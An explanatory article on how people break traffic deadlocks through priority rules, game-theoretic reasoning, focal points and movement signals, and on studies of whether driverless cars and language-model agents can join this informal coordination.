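# Can AI agents join the informal coordination people use to break deadlocks?

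## What a deadlock is and why rules alone do not always end it

Three cars reach a T-junction in a German town at the same moment, with no lights or priority signs. Seen from the side road, the driver on the left wants to go straight on, and the driver on the right wants to turn left into the side road. The driver in the side road wants to turn left out of it. Section 8 of the German road code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), gives priority to whoever comes from the right, so the left-hand car must wait for the one in the side road, which must wait for the right-hand car. Section 9 requires a turning driver to let oncoming traffic through, so the right-hand car must wait for the left-hand one. None of the three drivers may move, even though all of them have obeyed the law.

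A deadlock is a state in which each party waits for another to act first, so nobody can proceed. Deadlocks are not especially rare. *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, a 2026 study by Strelau and Deml at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), cites an observational count at one junction where 9% of the interactions between vehicles over five hours were deadlocks. People mostly resolve them informally, by edging forward, waving, or giving up their right of way. Driverless cars now use the same junctions, and programs built on language models can deadlock when several of them need the same file or tool at once. Whether they can take part in this informal coordination depends partly on what a deadlock is and why better rules alone do not eliminate it.

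### Four conditions

Computer scientists took the problem apart half a century ago, for programs competing over tape drives and disks. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, a survey from 1971, listed four conditions that must all hold at once:

- Exclusive use: only one party at a time can use the thing it needs.
- Hold and wait: each party keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
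- No forced removal: nobody can take a thing from its holder before the holder has finished with it.
- Circular wait: the parties form a closed chain, each waiting for something the next one holds.

When there is only one of each resource, the four conditions together guarantee a deadlock. If any one is missing, a deadlock cannot form. Coffman and colleagues illustrated this with cars jammed nose to tail around the four sides of a square. Each car occupies a stretch of road and cannot leave it until the stretch ahead is free. Two cars cannot share a stretch, and no crane is available to lift one out.

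The T-junction fits the scheme more loosely because none of the three cars occupies road that another needs. Each driver instead holds priority over one neighbour and keeps it while waiting for the other neighbour to go. This circle of waiting comes from the rules, so it is easier to break. A driver at the T-junction only has to give up priority, whereas a car jammed in the square may have to reverse.

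Livelock and starvation resemble deadlock. In a livelock, the parties keep adjusting to one another, but nobody gets through. Oracle's tutorial for the Java programming language gives the standard example of two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. The remedy differs from that for deadlock because somebody has to stop adjusting. The tutorial also describes starvation, in which one party never gets a turn because others keep taking theirs. A driver on a side road is in this position when traffic on the main road never breaks. Ordinary delay is milder than all three. Cars queuing at a red light also wait for one another, but the first car is waiting for a light that will change whatever the drivers do.

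### Where the rules run out

A deadlock needs all four conditions, so a designer can prevent it by ruling out one of them. Coffman and colleagues described three ways to do this. A program can request everything it needs at once and start only when it has it all. Section 11 of the German road code similarly forbids drivers to enter a junction, even on green, if they would have to stop on it. A program that is refused another resource can release what it holds, as a driver does by backing into a passing place. Or the designer can require every program to request resources in the same fixed order, so that no circle of programs waiting for one another can form.

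Priority rules are meant to provide such an order, but they rank cars in pairs. At the T-junction, the rules determine which car goes first in each of the three pairs, but together the three rankings form a cycle, so each car must wait for another.

Legislators have tried to fix this. In the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, another clause of section 11 requires a driver with priority to give it up when the traffic situation demands, and others may rely on this only once they have reached an understanding with that driver. The clause leaves open which of the three drivers should give up priority. Austria has a more specific rule. In the text on the legal database JUSLINE, a driver who stops, for almost any reason, gives up priority. That helps when one car stops before the others, but if all three stop together, all three drivers give up priority and the rule doesn't settle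 who goes first.

Rules can also cause a deadlock. In *Deadlock*, a page of the Java tutorial, two courteous friends follow the rule that whoever bows must stay bowed until the other has had a chance to bow back. The rule does not account for both friends bowing at the same time, and when they do, neither can rise.

One could still write a clause for exactly the three-car case, such as one giving the right-hand car priority. It would work if drivers noticed, in the few seconds they have, that it applied.

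### What drivers make of the three-car case

Strelau and Deml tested whether drivers notice a deadlock, by which they mean an arrangement in which nobody has priority, whether or not the cars have stopped. They ran the experiment online and analysed data from 140 people. Each person watched nine simulated videos, shot from the driver's seat, of a 50-metre approach to the junction. The videos covered all three approach directions and three widths of pavement, which brought the other cars into view earlier or later. Six more videos, of junctions without a deadlock, served as distractors. All three cars slowed down, and the video cut to black one second before they stopped. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100%, how likely they were to drive through first. One group answered only that question. The other three groups were also asked about the other cars, one about their direction of travel,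 one about who had right of way, and one about what the cars would do next.

The correct answer on right of way was "nobody", and participants gave it 6% of the time. Misread indicators explain only part of the failure, because the group asked about directions got both cars right in 77% of cases. Haste also explains only part of it, because just 16% of all participants answered correctly when shown a still diagram at the end with no time limit. About half gave priority to the car from the right and about a quarter to the car from the left. People most likely apply the familiar rule about traffic from the right and forget the one about oncoming traffic, which is also Strelau and Deml's interpretation.

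On average, participants put their chance of going first at 21%. Because everyone judged all three positions, the averages for each position can be added, and they total roughly 63%. The total should be 100%, since one of the cars has to go first. The shortfall is a rough measure of how much people expected someone else to go first.

Knowing the law did not help much. People who recognized that nobody had priority were about as reluctant to go as those who gave it to another car. Those who intended to go were the ones who wrongly believed they had priority. If all three drivers wrongly believed that the right-hand car goes first, the mistake would break the deadlock, because that car would go and the others would wait. But the answers differed by position. The right-hand car was given priority in 81% of answers from the side road and 44% from the left-hand car. From the right-hand car itself,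 only 32% of answers gave it priority, while 49% gave priority to the car opposite.

Participants also paid attention to the wrong car. Those coming from the left let their plans depend on what they expected the car from the right to do, although the rules required that car to yield to them, so it had no priority over them to give up. If a driver flashes the headlights to say "after you", the wrong person may therefore read the signal. Strelau and Deml recommend that a driverless car coming from the right break the deadlock by rolling slowly forward and going first, while one coming from the left or the side road is in a worse position to do this. They have not tested this advice on passengers.

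These findings come from people watching a film on a screen, with time to think and no risk of a crash, and the film ended just before any negotiation could start. They are good evidence of the beliefs drivers bring to a standoff, but much weaker evidence of how, or how fast, drivers resolve it.

### The standoff as a game

Even drivers who understand the situation perfectly can get stuck, as in this small game. Two cars face each other at a gap wide enough for one. Both drivers choose at the same moment whether to go or wait. The numbers are illustrative scores, with the row driver's first.

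| | The other goes | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. It has two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver would gain by switching alone. Either outcome is fine, but the drivers are in identical positions, and nothing in the table favours one outcome over the other. If they also reason identically, the only equilibrium left is for both to choose at random with the same odds.

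Those odds follow from a simple requirement. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. Going then scores −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 − 13*p*, and waiting scores *p*. A driver will only leave the choice to chance if both options are equally good, so 3 − 13*p* = *p*, and *p* = 3/14, or about 21%. (The match with the Karlsruhe figure is an accident of the scores chosen.)

With both drivers playing those odds, a single round turns out as follows:

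- Both wait with probability (11/14)², a standoff 62% of the time.
- Both go with probability (3/14)², a crash 5% of the time.
- Exactly one goes in the remaining 34% or so.

The average score is 3/14, about 0.21 per driver. Under any rule that names who goes first, even a silly one such as the older car or the taller driver, one driver scores 3 and the other 1. That average of 2 is more than nine times as high. Even a driver who always has to wait does better with 1 than by leaving the choice to chance. So both have reason to welcome almost any ordering, provided that both know it and expect the other to follow it. Trying again after each standoff is a poor substitute for a rule, because drivers who kept to the same odds would need 2.6 rounds on average, and 12% of their encounters would end in a crash.

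Making a crash worse does not break the deadlock either. Crashes become very rare, but hardly anyone gets through. Roth (2017), in *NETS 412*, lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, works through a version in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 1 by going alone and gets nothing by waiting. Each driver stops with probability 100/101, so both stop about 98% of the time. Changing the −10 in the table above to −100 raises the share of standoffs from 62% to 94%.

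A traffic light can break the deadlock by coordinating the two drivers' choices. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes it as a correlation device, an outside signal on which both drivers can base their actions. The unmarked junction has no such signal, so the drivers must find something else to coordinate by.

Real road users also have more than one chance to choose. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) models the approach as many small games, in each of which both parties choose fast or slow. In the model's solution, each party becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. Once one yields and the other does not, the symmetry is broken and the other passes first. Soni and Fox had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle that followed this model. The pedestrians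 yielded more as they got closer, much as the model predicted, and they won 57% of the contested moments.

The best fit, though, implied that pedestrians considered a collision no worse than losing three seconds, which nobody would think of a real collision. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, a person on board could cut the motor, and the three pedestrians who forced an emergency stop said they had been testing that person. Soni and Fox suspect that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of a machine coming too close. The experiment supports the general form of the model, but we can learn little from it about what people will risk in traffic.

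### Ways of doing better than chance

People get past a deadlock through symmetry breaking, meaning anything that makes parties in identical positions act differently. When two people meet at a doorway, one slows just enough to let the other through, and both keep close to their preferred pace. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of how robots cope with doorways, corridors and crossings, note that robots without such a mechanism may stop or oscillate.

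People can break a deadlock in several ways. One option may stand out to everyone, which theorists call a focal point. A movement can also serve as a signal. *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*, by Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues, sorts what drivers do at narrow passages and T-junctions into offensive and defensive behaviour, and drivers respond to the defensive kind. A convention is one of several equally workable patterns, which people follow because they expect everyone else to. Someone can also concede and take the 1 instead of holding out for the 3, or bend a rule, for instance by putting two wheels on the kerb so that the other car fits past.

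Driverless cars and LLM agents now face the same problem. A driverless car tracks its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, predicts where other road users will go, and revises its own path and speed many times a second. Remote staff can answer its queries, usually without steering it. Other road users can see the car move, so it can at least signal by edging forward or hanging back. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, chooses actions step by step. The surrounding software describes the situation in words, carries out the action the model picks, and reports the result. If LLM agents must all choose at the same moment, none can see another hesitate.

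## How people agree without talking, and whether language models can

People can match one another's choices even when neither can see the other hesitate. The economist Thomas Schelling described how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In an informal survey, he asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Plenty of other places would have worked equally well, but Grand Central was the focal point because each person could expect the other to choose it too.

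Classical game theory can't explain this, because it considers only the payoffs of each outcome. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Every match wins the same prize, so the theory gives no reason to prefer any number, and two people who choose at random will match 1% of the time. But 1 and 100 are the ends of the range and 50 is roughly its middle, so someone looking for a number the other person will also think of can ignore most of the rest. Schelling thought that open negotiations also depend on shared expectations. He told the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, that something has to bring the two sides to expect the same outcome.

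### The deal they would have struck

A meeting place suits both people equally, but at a narrow gap each driver would rather go first, so it matters which driver the obvious answer favors. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that each party works out the deal the two would strike if they could talk, and then acts on it.

If each driver's choice depends on what the other will do, neither has anywhere to start. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, argue that thinking harder about the other person only adds more steps to this circular reasoning. In the theory, both drivers instead ask, "What would we agree?" Because the question is the same for both, they can reach the same answer separately.

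Misyak and Chater's formal version first rules out any agreement that one party could break to its own gain and the other's loss. It then multiplies the two parties' gains, compared with having no agreement, and picks the agreement with the largest product. This measure comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose two players can settle on 10 points for one and 1 for the other, or on 5 each, and get nothing otherwise. The method picks the even split, because its product is 25 and the uneven split's is 10, even though the uneven split has the larger total (11 against 10). The second player would also be unlikely to accept the uneven split.

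An imagined bargain can draw only on common ground, meaning facts that both parties know and know that the other knows. Chater and colleagues illustrate this with two business rivals at a seaside restaurant. They must sit opposite each other, and in one pair of chairs, one has a perfect view and the other has none. One rival lives far inland and has not seen the sea for years, while the other sees it every day. If they talked, the inlander would probably get the view. But if each learned about the other through private research, those facts are not common ground, and the inlander would seem rude simply taking the good chair. Power matters as well. A gangster takes the best seat and his sidekick takes the worst without any need to discuss it.

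Misyak and Chater tested the theory on 18 students at the University of Warwick. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores more by betraying the other whatever the other does, the students chose betrayal 92.5% of the time. Another game added a third option, which was to cooperate but give up 1 point to set a trap that leaves a betrayer with −100. Setting the trap always scores 1 point less than simply cooperating, so purely self-interested players should never set it, and should betray each other as before. Players who could talk would agree to set it often enough that betrayal scores less on average than cooperation, which requires setting it just over one time in 14. The students set it 22% of the time and chose betrayal only 9% of the time.

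The group was small, and the students saw the result of every round, so some may have learned to avoid the trap. Learning cannot explain everything, because betrayal was already below 25% when they first played a simpler version of the game. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that people could also set traps because they want the other player to do badly, or because their choices are partly random.

A more basic objection is that an imagined bargain binds nobody. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If so, a driver has no rational grounds to expect the other driver to keep to an imagined bargain. This is a good objection to virtual bargaining as a theory of what people ought to do. As a description of what people actually do, the theory requires only that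 most of them reason this way most of the time. They need not do it consciously. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, people often behave as if they had negotiated, without imagining any conversation, which would suit a driver with two seconds to decide. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because people may have no train of thought to report.

### Two cars and a lay-by

*Negotiating the traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2019) applies the theory to driving. An obstruction blocks one car's lane, so its driver has to move into the path of an oncoming car. The two drivers are in the go-or-wait game. If the oncoming driver indicates left and the only turning is a side road level with the obstruction, that driver needs the disputed stretch of road, so the first driver should wait. If there is also a driveway just before the side road, the same signal may mean that the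 oncoming car will turn off early and leave the road clear.

Chater and colleagues doubt that a programmer could write a fixed set of rules that covers all such variations. Predicting the other car's path as if it were just a moving object does not work either, because the path depends on what the other driver expects the first car to do. They suggest that driverless cars should also work out what the drivers would agree to do. Their paper is a short research proposal, part-funded by Jaguar Land Rover, and reports no driving experiment.

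Focal points and virtual bargaining can lead to different behaviour on a narrow street. Cars A and B meet head-on, and A has a lay-by beside it. The lay-by is the only feature that distinguishes their positions, so it is focal, and A pulls in. Virtual bargaining gives the same answer for a different reason. In this invented scoring, getting through is worth 10 to each driver and staying stuck is worth 0. Pulling in takes 1 off A's score, while reversing a long way would take 6 off B's. If A is towing a caravan, pulling in is more awkward and takes off 8. Each cell multiplies A's gain by B's.

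| | A pulls in | B reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no caravan** | 9 × 10 = 90 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| **A is towing a caravan** | 2 × 10 = 20 | 10 × 4 = 40 |

With the caravan, the lay-by stands out as much as before, but the better bargain is for B to reverse. Power can also change who gives way. In Warwick Business School's *autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads*, the car with the shorter distance to reverse gives way on a country lane, but a tank or a minister's car would win any negotiation whatever the layout.

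The idea of focal points rules out little in advance, because almost anything can turn out to have been the obvious feature. A defender could say that a caravan or a tank stands out too. Virtual bargaining makes a firmer prediction, provided that both drivers can judge how bad each option would be for each of them, but it can't decide between two equally good bargains, as when there is a lay-by beside each car. Misyak and Chater accept that whatever comes to mind first may then settle the matter, as when two people who must name the same make of car both think of Ford. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since people can use their interests to narrow down the options and salience to choose among those that remain.

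### What language models find obvious

Language models may have absorbed much of what people find obvious from their training text. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that the economist Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues asked about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham in a 2010 study. Each city had 14 multiple-choice questions. One offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. Participants either simply picked an option, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to choose the same option as the partner.

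Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. For the guessing and matching tasks, the prompt described the model's partner as another language model. The main analysis covers seven models with downloadable weights, from Meta's Llama family, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's GPT-oss. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models now exist. An appendix adds GPT 5.4 and two versions of Gemini.

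The measure of success is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten people answer the question about times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, three Friday lunchtime and one Monday morning. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one person and then another, and the two answers match in 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of them, so two people picked at random will match 40% of the time. Aharon and colleagues then multiply by the number of options, here five, to get a normalised score of 2. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and if everyone chose the same option the score would be 5.

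When the task was simply to pick, the models matched one another far more than people did, because a model tends to repeat itself while people follow their own tastes and choose different things. When the task was to match, the seven models pooled together did about as well as people in Amsterdam and clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

Part of the Nottingham shortfall seems to come from mixing models by different makers. The appendix also gives scores for the Llama and Qwen families separately, and on the matching task they look much better:

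| Normalised score when trying to match | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, culture prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, culture prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The appendix is not entirely consistent, because according to its text people still did better in Nottingham even when the models came from one family. But another experiment supports the idea that mixing models hurts coordination. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people open questions, such as naming any city in the world. When the aim was to match, two copies of the same model succeeded 72% of the time, two randomly paired models 52%, and two people 31%. When the aim was to differ, copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of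 the time, compared with 4% for people. Two drivers at a gap have to do different things, so being good at matching helps them only if they can pick the same plan for who does what.

On the questions where models did worst in Nottingham, they often missed the answer that people converged on. People trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from the times of the week, while the models split between two answers. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people settled on money and scored 4.33, meaning two of them would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Asked for a year from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which is a good reason for it to stand out but one that few people would notice.

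Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve performance and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to coordinate when the partner may see the list in a different order.

A prompt about local culture helped. It told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or have. On the question about times of the week, the score rose to 4.74. This prompt also changed the partner from a machine to a person, but that change alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models their partner was a person changed their agreement by only about one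 percentage point, though with other questions and mostly other models. Two further prompts had little effect overall. One asked for the option most unlike the rest, and the other listed general features that make an option stand out.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a looser test of what stands out, using maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers. The models had to predict where searchers would find each hiker. The best of four prompts about landmarks and likely routes reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature, that prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement using the true location, which a search team would not know.

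### People and models together

A high score means that the members of a group agree with one another, so two groups can both score well while choosing different things. When people tried to match each other's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they favoured Florida. Models prompted to find the odd one out favoured Ontario, the only option in Canada. The models scored 2.86 and the people 2.88, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match.

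Aharon and colleagues measured this by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the larger GPT-oss model. On the Nottingham matching task, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone, or about 1.31 compared with about 2.18. If half the answers came from each side, half the pairs in the mixed group were a person and a model, a quarter were two people and a quarter were two models. If the model pairs matched only at the chance level of 1, the person–model pairs scored about 1.03, and if the model pairs did better than chance, the person–model pairs scored even lower. On this rough estimate, a person and the model agreed no more often than two people choosing at random. The culture prompt reduced the loss to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

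In the study's other game, the Bargaining Table, the players have competing interests. Two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. One board has discs worth 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. There are 32 ways to divide them, six of which give each player 6 points. Each player scores the same in all six, but one of them gives every disc to the nearer player, a rule both could easily think of.

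GPT-oss played this game well when paired with recorded choices from 93 students. Over ten boards, two people together scored about 51 points, while a person and the model scored about 61, whichever side the model took. The human side did better with the larger GPT-oss model, averaging 32 points when the model played blue, compared with 19 for the smaller one. Extra reasoning again made no difference. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player did better than the model, with a joint score of 66 or 76 depending on which side it played.

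The study used recorded choices instead of live play. This is a reasonable substitute in a game where both sides choose once and simultaneously, since a live partner would not see the model's choice either. But the students did not know they would face a machine, and people may choose differently if they know. The main finding of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) is in its title. A player who expects cooperation might leave more discs for the other side, or claim more, hoping the machine will concede.

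Ballestero and colleagues did not pair people with models. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played live against an LLM agent, with an experimenter relaying each side's choices, but the game was a prisoner's dilemma, which tests whether players will trust each other. Players can do well at it without sharing a sense of what is obvious.

Having different senses of which plan is obvious can be worse than having no idea. Two parties who each toss a coin between two plans will match half the time, but if each confidently follows a different plan, they never will. Suppose a person is towing the caravan in car A, and B is driverless. The person expects B to reverse because that is plainly easier. If B's software gives more weight to the lay-by, B will wait for A to pull in. Both stand still, and neither has much reason to try something else, since each has a good reason to expect the other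 to move.

People may also misread such a failure. Chater and colleagues point out that we tend to assume others know what we know, so we blame bad faith when the other party did not share our assumptions. A driver might decide that the machine is being stubborn, or stop looking for a bargain altogether. Misyak and Chater argue that nobody can form a virtual bargain with a partner whose moves come from a random device, because such a partner cannot keep to one. A driver who finds a machine unpredictable may treat it in much the same way.

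In a larger group, several agents running the same model will often agree among themselves, which can leave the person as the odd one out. The agents' agreement may look like successful coordination to whoever is monitoring them. A culture prompt narrows the gap, but somebody has to know which people the agents will meet. The Nottingham answers come from a small group more than 15 years ago, and people in another city might find different answers obvious.

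At the restaurant, the inlander can solve the problem by mentioning on the way to the table that they haven't seen the sea for 20 years. Both diners then know this, and each knows that the other knows. LLM agents that share a message channel with people can also create this shared knowledge by sending a message, but a driverless car mostly has to do it through its movements.

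## Movement and gesture as signals between road users

When a driver approaches a narrow gap, the oncoming driver draws a conclusion from whether the car slows or keeps coming. Such a movement is an implicit signal, because it both moves the car and shows others what the driver intends. Flashing the headlights or waving is an explicit signal, which only communicates. Strelau and colleagues apply a maxim from communication theory to driving: one cannot *not* communicate. Drivers cannot stop others from reading their movements, so people sometimes act on signals that nobody meant to send.

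A driver who stops short of the gap is offering it to the other driver, who accepts by driving through and may raise a hand in thanks. A driver who wants to go first can request the gap by edging towards it, or insist on it by keeping up speed. Any of these signals can break the symmetry between the two drivers, as long as the other driver notices it, understands it as intended and responds in time.

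### Five elements of movement

Barry Brown, who studies how people and computers interact at Stockholm University and the University of Copenhagen, worked with other researchers on video of road users in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. They described five elements of movement, which The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* lists as gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine them to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences. Everyday driving has examples of each:

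- Gaps: a driver in a slow queue hangs back, which leaves room for someone waiting to pull in.
- Speed: a car that holds its speed towards a junction looks as if it will go through, and one that slows looks as if it will give way.
- Position: at a four-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, a driver creeps forward to show the others that they should wait.
- Indicating: an oncoming driver signals a turn before the narrow stretch, and so will not need it.
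- Stopping: a driver halts well short of the narrow stretch and leaves it free.

The meaning of each element depends on where it happens. Vice describes an early collection of 93 videos that Brown gathered from YouTube, most showing Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot and nine showing Google's self-driving cars. In one, two self-driving cars were waiting at a red light with a gap between them, and a human driver took the gap as a polite invitation to merge, but the cars were only keeping a safe distance. People generally close up at a red light, so a gap there looks deliberate, and software that keeps its distance everywhere will leave gaps that other drivers mistake for invitations.

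Another video shows a Google car trying to claim its turn at a four-way stop by creeping forward. This was the right signal for the situation, but the car moved so little that the other driver did not notice.

People seem to trust a car's movement more than its lights. Strelau and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw a car approach a junction with either a correct or a false turn signal. They predicted the car's path better when the signal was correct, but they were usually right even when it was false. They also did better with videos than with still pictures, presumably because a video shows the car braking.

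### Offensive and defensive driving

Observers from KIT watched a T-junction and a narrow passage in Karlsruhe for five hours each, and recorded 33 encounters at the junction and 40 at the passage. At the junction they counted 71 implicit signals and 32 explicit ones, mostly indicators. At the passage, drivers who arrived first but went second had mostly stopped, while those who arrived second but went first had mostly kept their speed or accelerated.

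Strelau and colleagues call stopping and braking defensive, and holding speed and accelerating offensive. To find out whether other drivers respond to the difference, the KIT team ran two experiments on a traffic training ground. Examiners drove the other cars and followed scripts, three defensive and three offensive, and each participant met every script twice. At the narrow passage, 22 people took part:

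| What the oncoming car did | How often the participant went first |
|---|---|
| Stopped clearly | 83% |
| Braked to 15 km/h and flashed its headlights | 83% |
| Stopped clearly and flashed its headlights | 75% |
| Accelerated | 35% |
| Kept its speed | 31% |
| Braked to 15 km/h and kept coming | 9% |

The last row is the most useful for anyone programming a car. Braking to 15 km/h and then driving on deterred people more than accelerating at them did, and it also made them feel least safe. A car that does this seems to yield and take the gap at the same time. Participants felt safest when the oncoming car braked and flashed its headlights. The flash may not be the only reason, because in that script the examiner also then let the participant through.

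The T-junction results, from 20 people, are less clear-cut. In one script, one of the other two cars slowed, stopped and flashed its headlights while the other indicated and stopped, and participants went first 58% of the time. Without the flash, the figure fell to 5%, or about 2 runs in 40. A driver who stops at a narrow passage is almost certainly letting the other driver through, but one who stops in a three-way standoff may just be waiting. In another script, which the researchers had classed as offensive, both cars only slowed down, yet participants went first 56% of the time. Sorting behaviour into offensive and defensive therefore works less well for three cars at a junction than for two at a narrow passage, where it works well.

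The participants themselves gave explicit signals in only 42 of the 240 runs at the junction. Half of these signals went to the driver on their right, who already had priority, so the participants were not giving up any right of way.

Strelau and colleagues recommend that an automated car at a narrow passage let the human driver go first, and signal this with a clear stop or a headlight flash. At the T-junction they lean towards the car going first, because people there felt more confident going second or third. The car should signal this by holding its speed, since no lamp or gesture clearly means "I am going". Accelerating would also make people wait, but participants saw it as uncooperative. The advice rests on small groups of drivers, nearly all men and about 24 years old on average, who were interacting with human examiners. People might not trust a driverless car as much.

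### Where people use their hands

Explicit signals matter more in some places than the Karlsruhe counts suggest. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) used video of everyday driving to study moments when drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common where the right of way was ambiguous. Drivers used them to sort out who would go, and pedestrians used them to say thank you.

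The two studies fit together if people save gestures for cases that movement leaves open. The headlight flash at the KIT junction resolved such a case. An experiment that Strelau and colleagues cite also supports this, since a hand gesture combined with a car's movement changed drivers' expectations and decisions more than the movement did alone. But the Boston researchers looked only at moments when the driver gave way, so their results cannot show how often a gesture fails, or what happens when a driver waves a pedestrian back.

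Eye contact probably matters less than drivers think. In research on drivers and pedestrians that the KIT team reviews, people used it only to confirm what they had already worked out. In an automated car it can even mislead, because the person in the driver's seat may be watching the road without driving.

### The halting problem

*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines how self-driving cars give way and respond when others do. It analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts filmed while riding in Waymo and Tesla cars. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) retells one scene. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on.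 It stops next to them anyway for 11 seconds. As the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat shouts out of the window, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

The family behaved sensibly throughout. When the car slowed, it seemed to be offering to let them cross, and they waved to decline. When it then stopped and stayed there, it seemed to be insisting, so they eventually accepted. But according to Brown, the car had stopped to avoid hitting pedestrians and did not understand their signals. Its stop looked like a promise to wait, but its driving did not reflect any such commitment.

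The video cannot show which part of the software was at fault, and each possible fault would need a different repair. The car may have failed to detect the wave, or detected it but not used it in deciding what to do. It may also have understood the scene well enough but taken too long to respond.

Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a self-driving car that had the right of way at an intersection but let five other cars go first. Brown explained that it had missed the importance of timing, such as the way other drivers slowed to show that they would yield. If the car does not move promptly, the driver who slowed will reasonably conclude that it is giving way, and go. The next driver can interpret the car's hesitation in the same way.

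Human drivers also misread one another, but they can usually clear up the mistake with a gesture, the horn or a glance. According to The Conversation, driverless cars could do none of this, and in the videos they most often responded to anything unusual by stopping, even for a slightly misplaced traffic cone or a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. In a standoff, this supposedly neutral choice leaves other people to guess whether the car is yielding or stuck.

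*The Halting Problem* is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to how well particular cars drive. Its videos date from 2023 or earlier, and they mix a Tesla system that needed a human supervisor with Waymo cars designed to drive without one. People also tend to upload rides where something happened, so the collection shows what kinds of misunderstanding occur but not how often.

### Newer footage

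Some of the same misunderstandings appear in later fieldwork. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (early 2026), Brown describes filming self-driving cars at four-way stops in the United States. The cars stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When one does go, it sometimes starts at the same moment as another car and then stops again, which makes both its move and the other driver's hard to interpret. Brown gives no counts, so this is an expert's impression of a recurring problem, and it may not apply equally to every company's cars.

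Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who rode on self-driving shuttle buses and filmed them for the same project, argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a person who pauses to think is still sending signals. If people are making room for a bus, it should move into the space promptly, because they will soon assume that it isn't going to.

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) found that halting causes problems indoors as well. They recorded six hours of video of two kinds of floor-cleaning robot at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child, and all four people stop. After the robot does nothing for a few seconds, they walk around it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other. The robot then moves off again into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child along,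 almost at a run, to get past.

When two pedestrians are about to collide, a step to the side both avoids the other person and prompts them to adjust. Brown and colleagues argue that the robot missed this second part. It neither kept still for the people walking around it nor moved out of their way.

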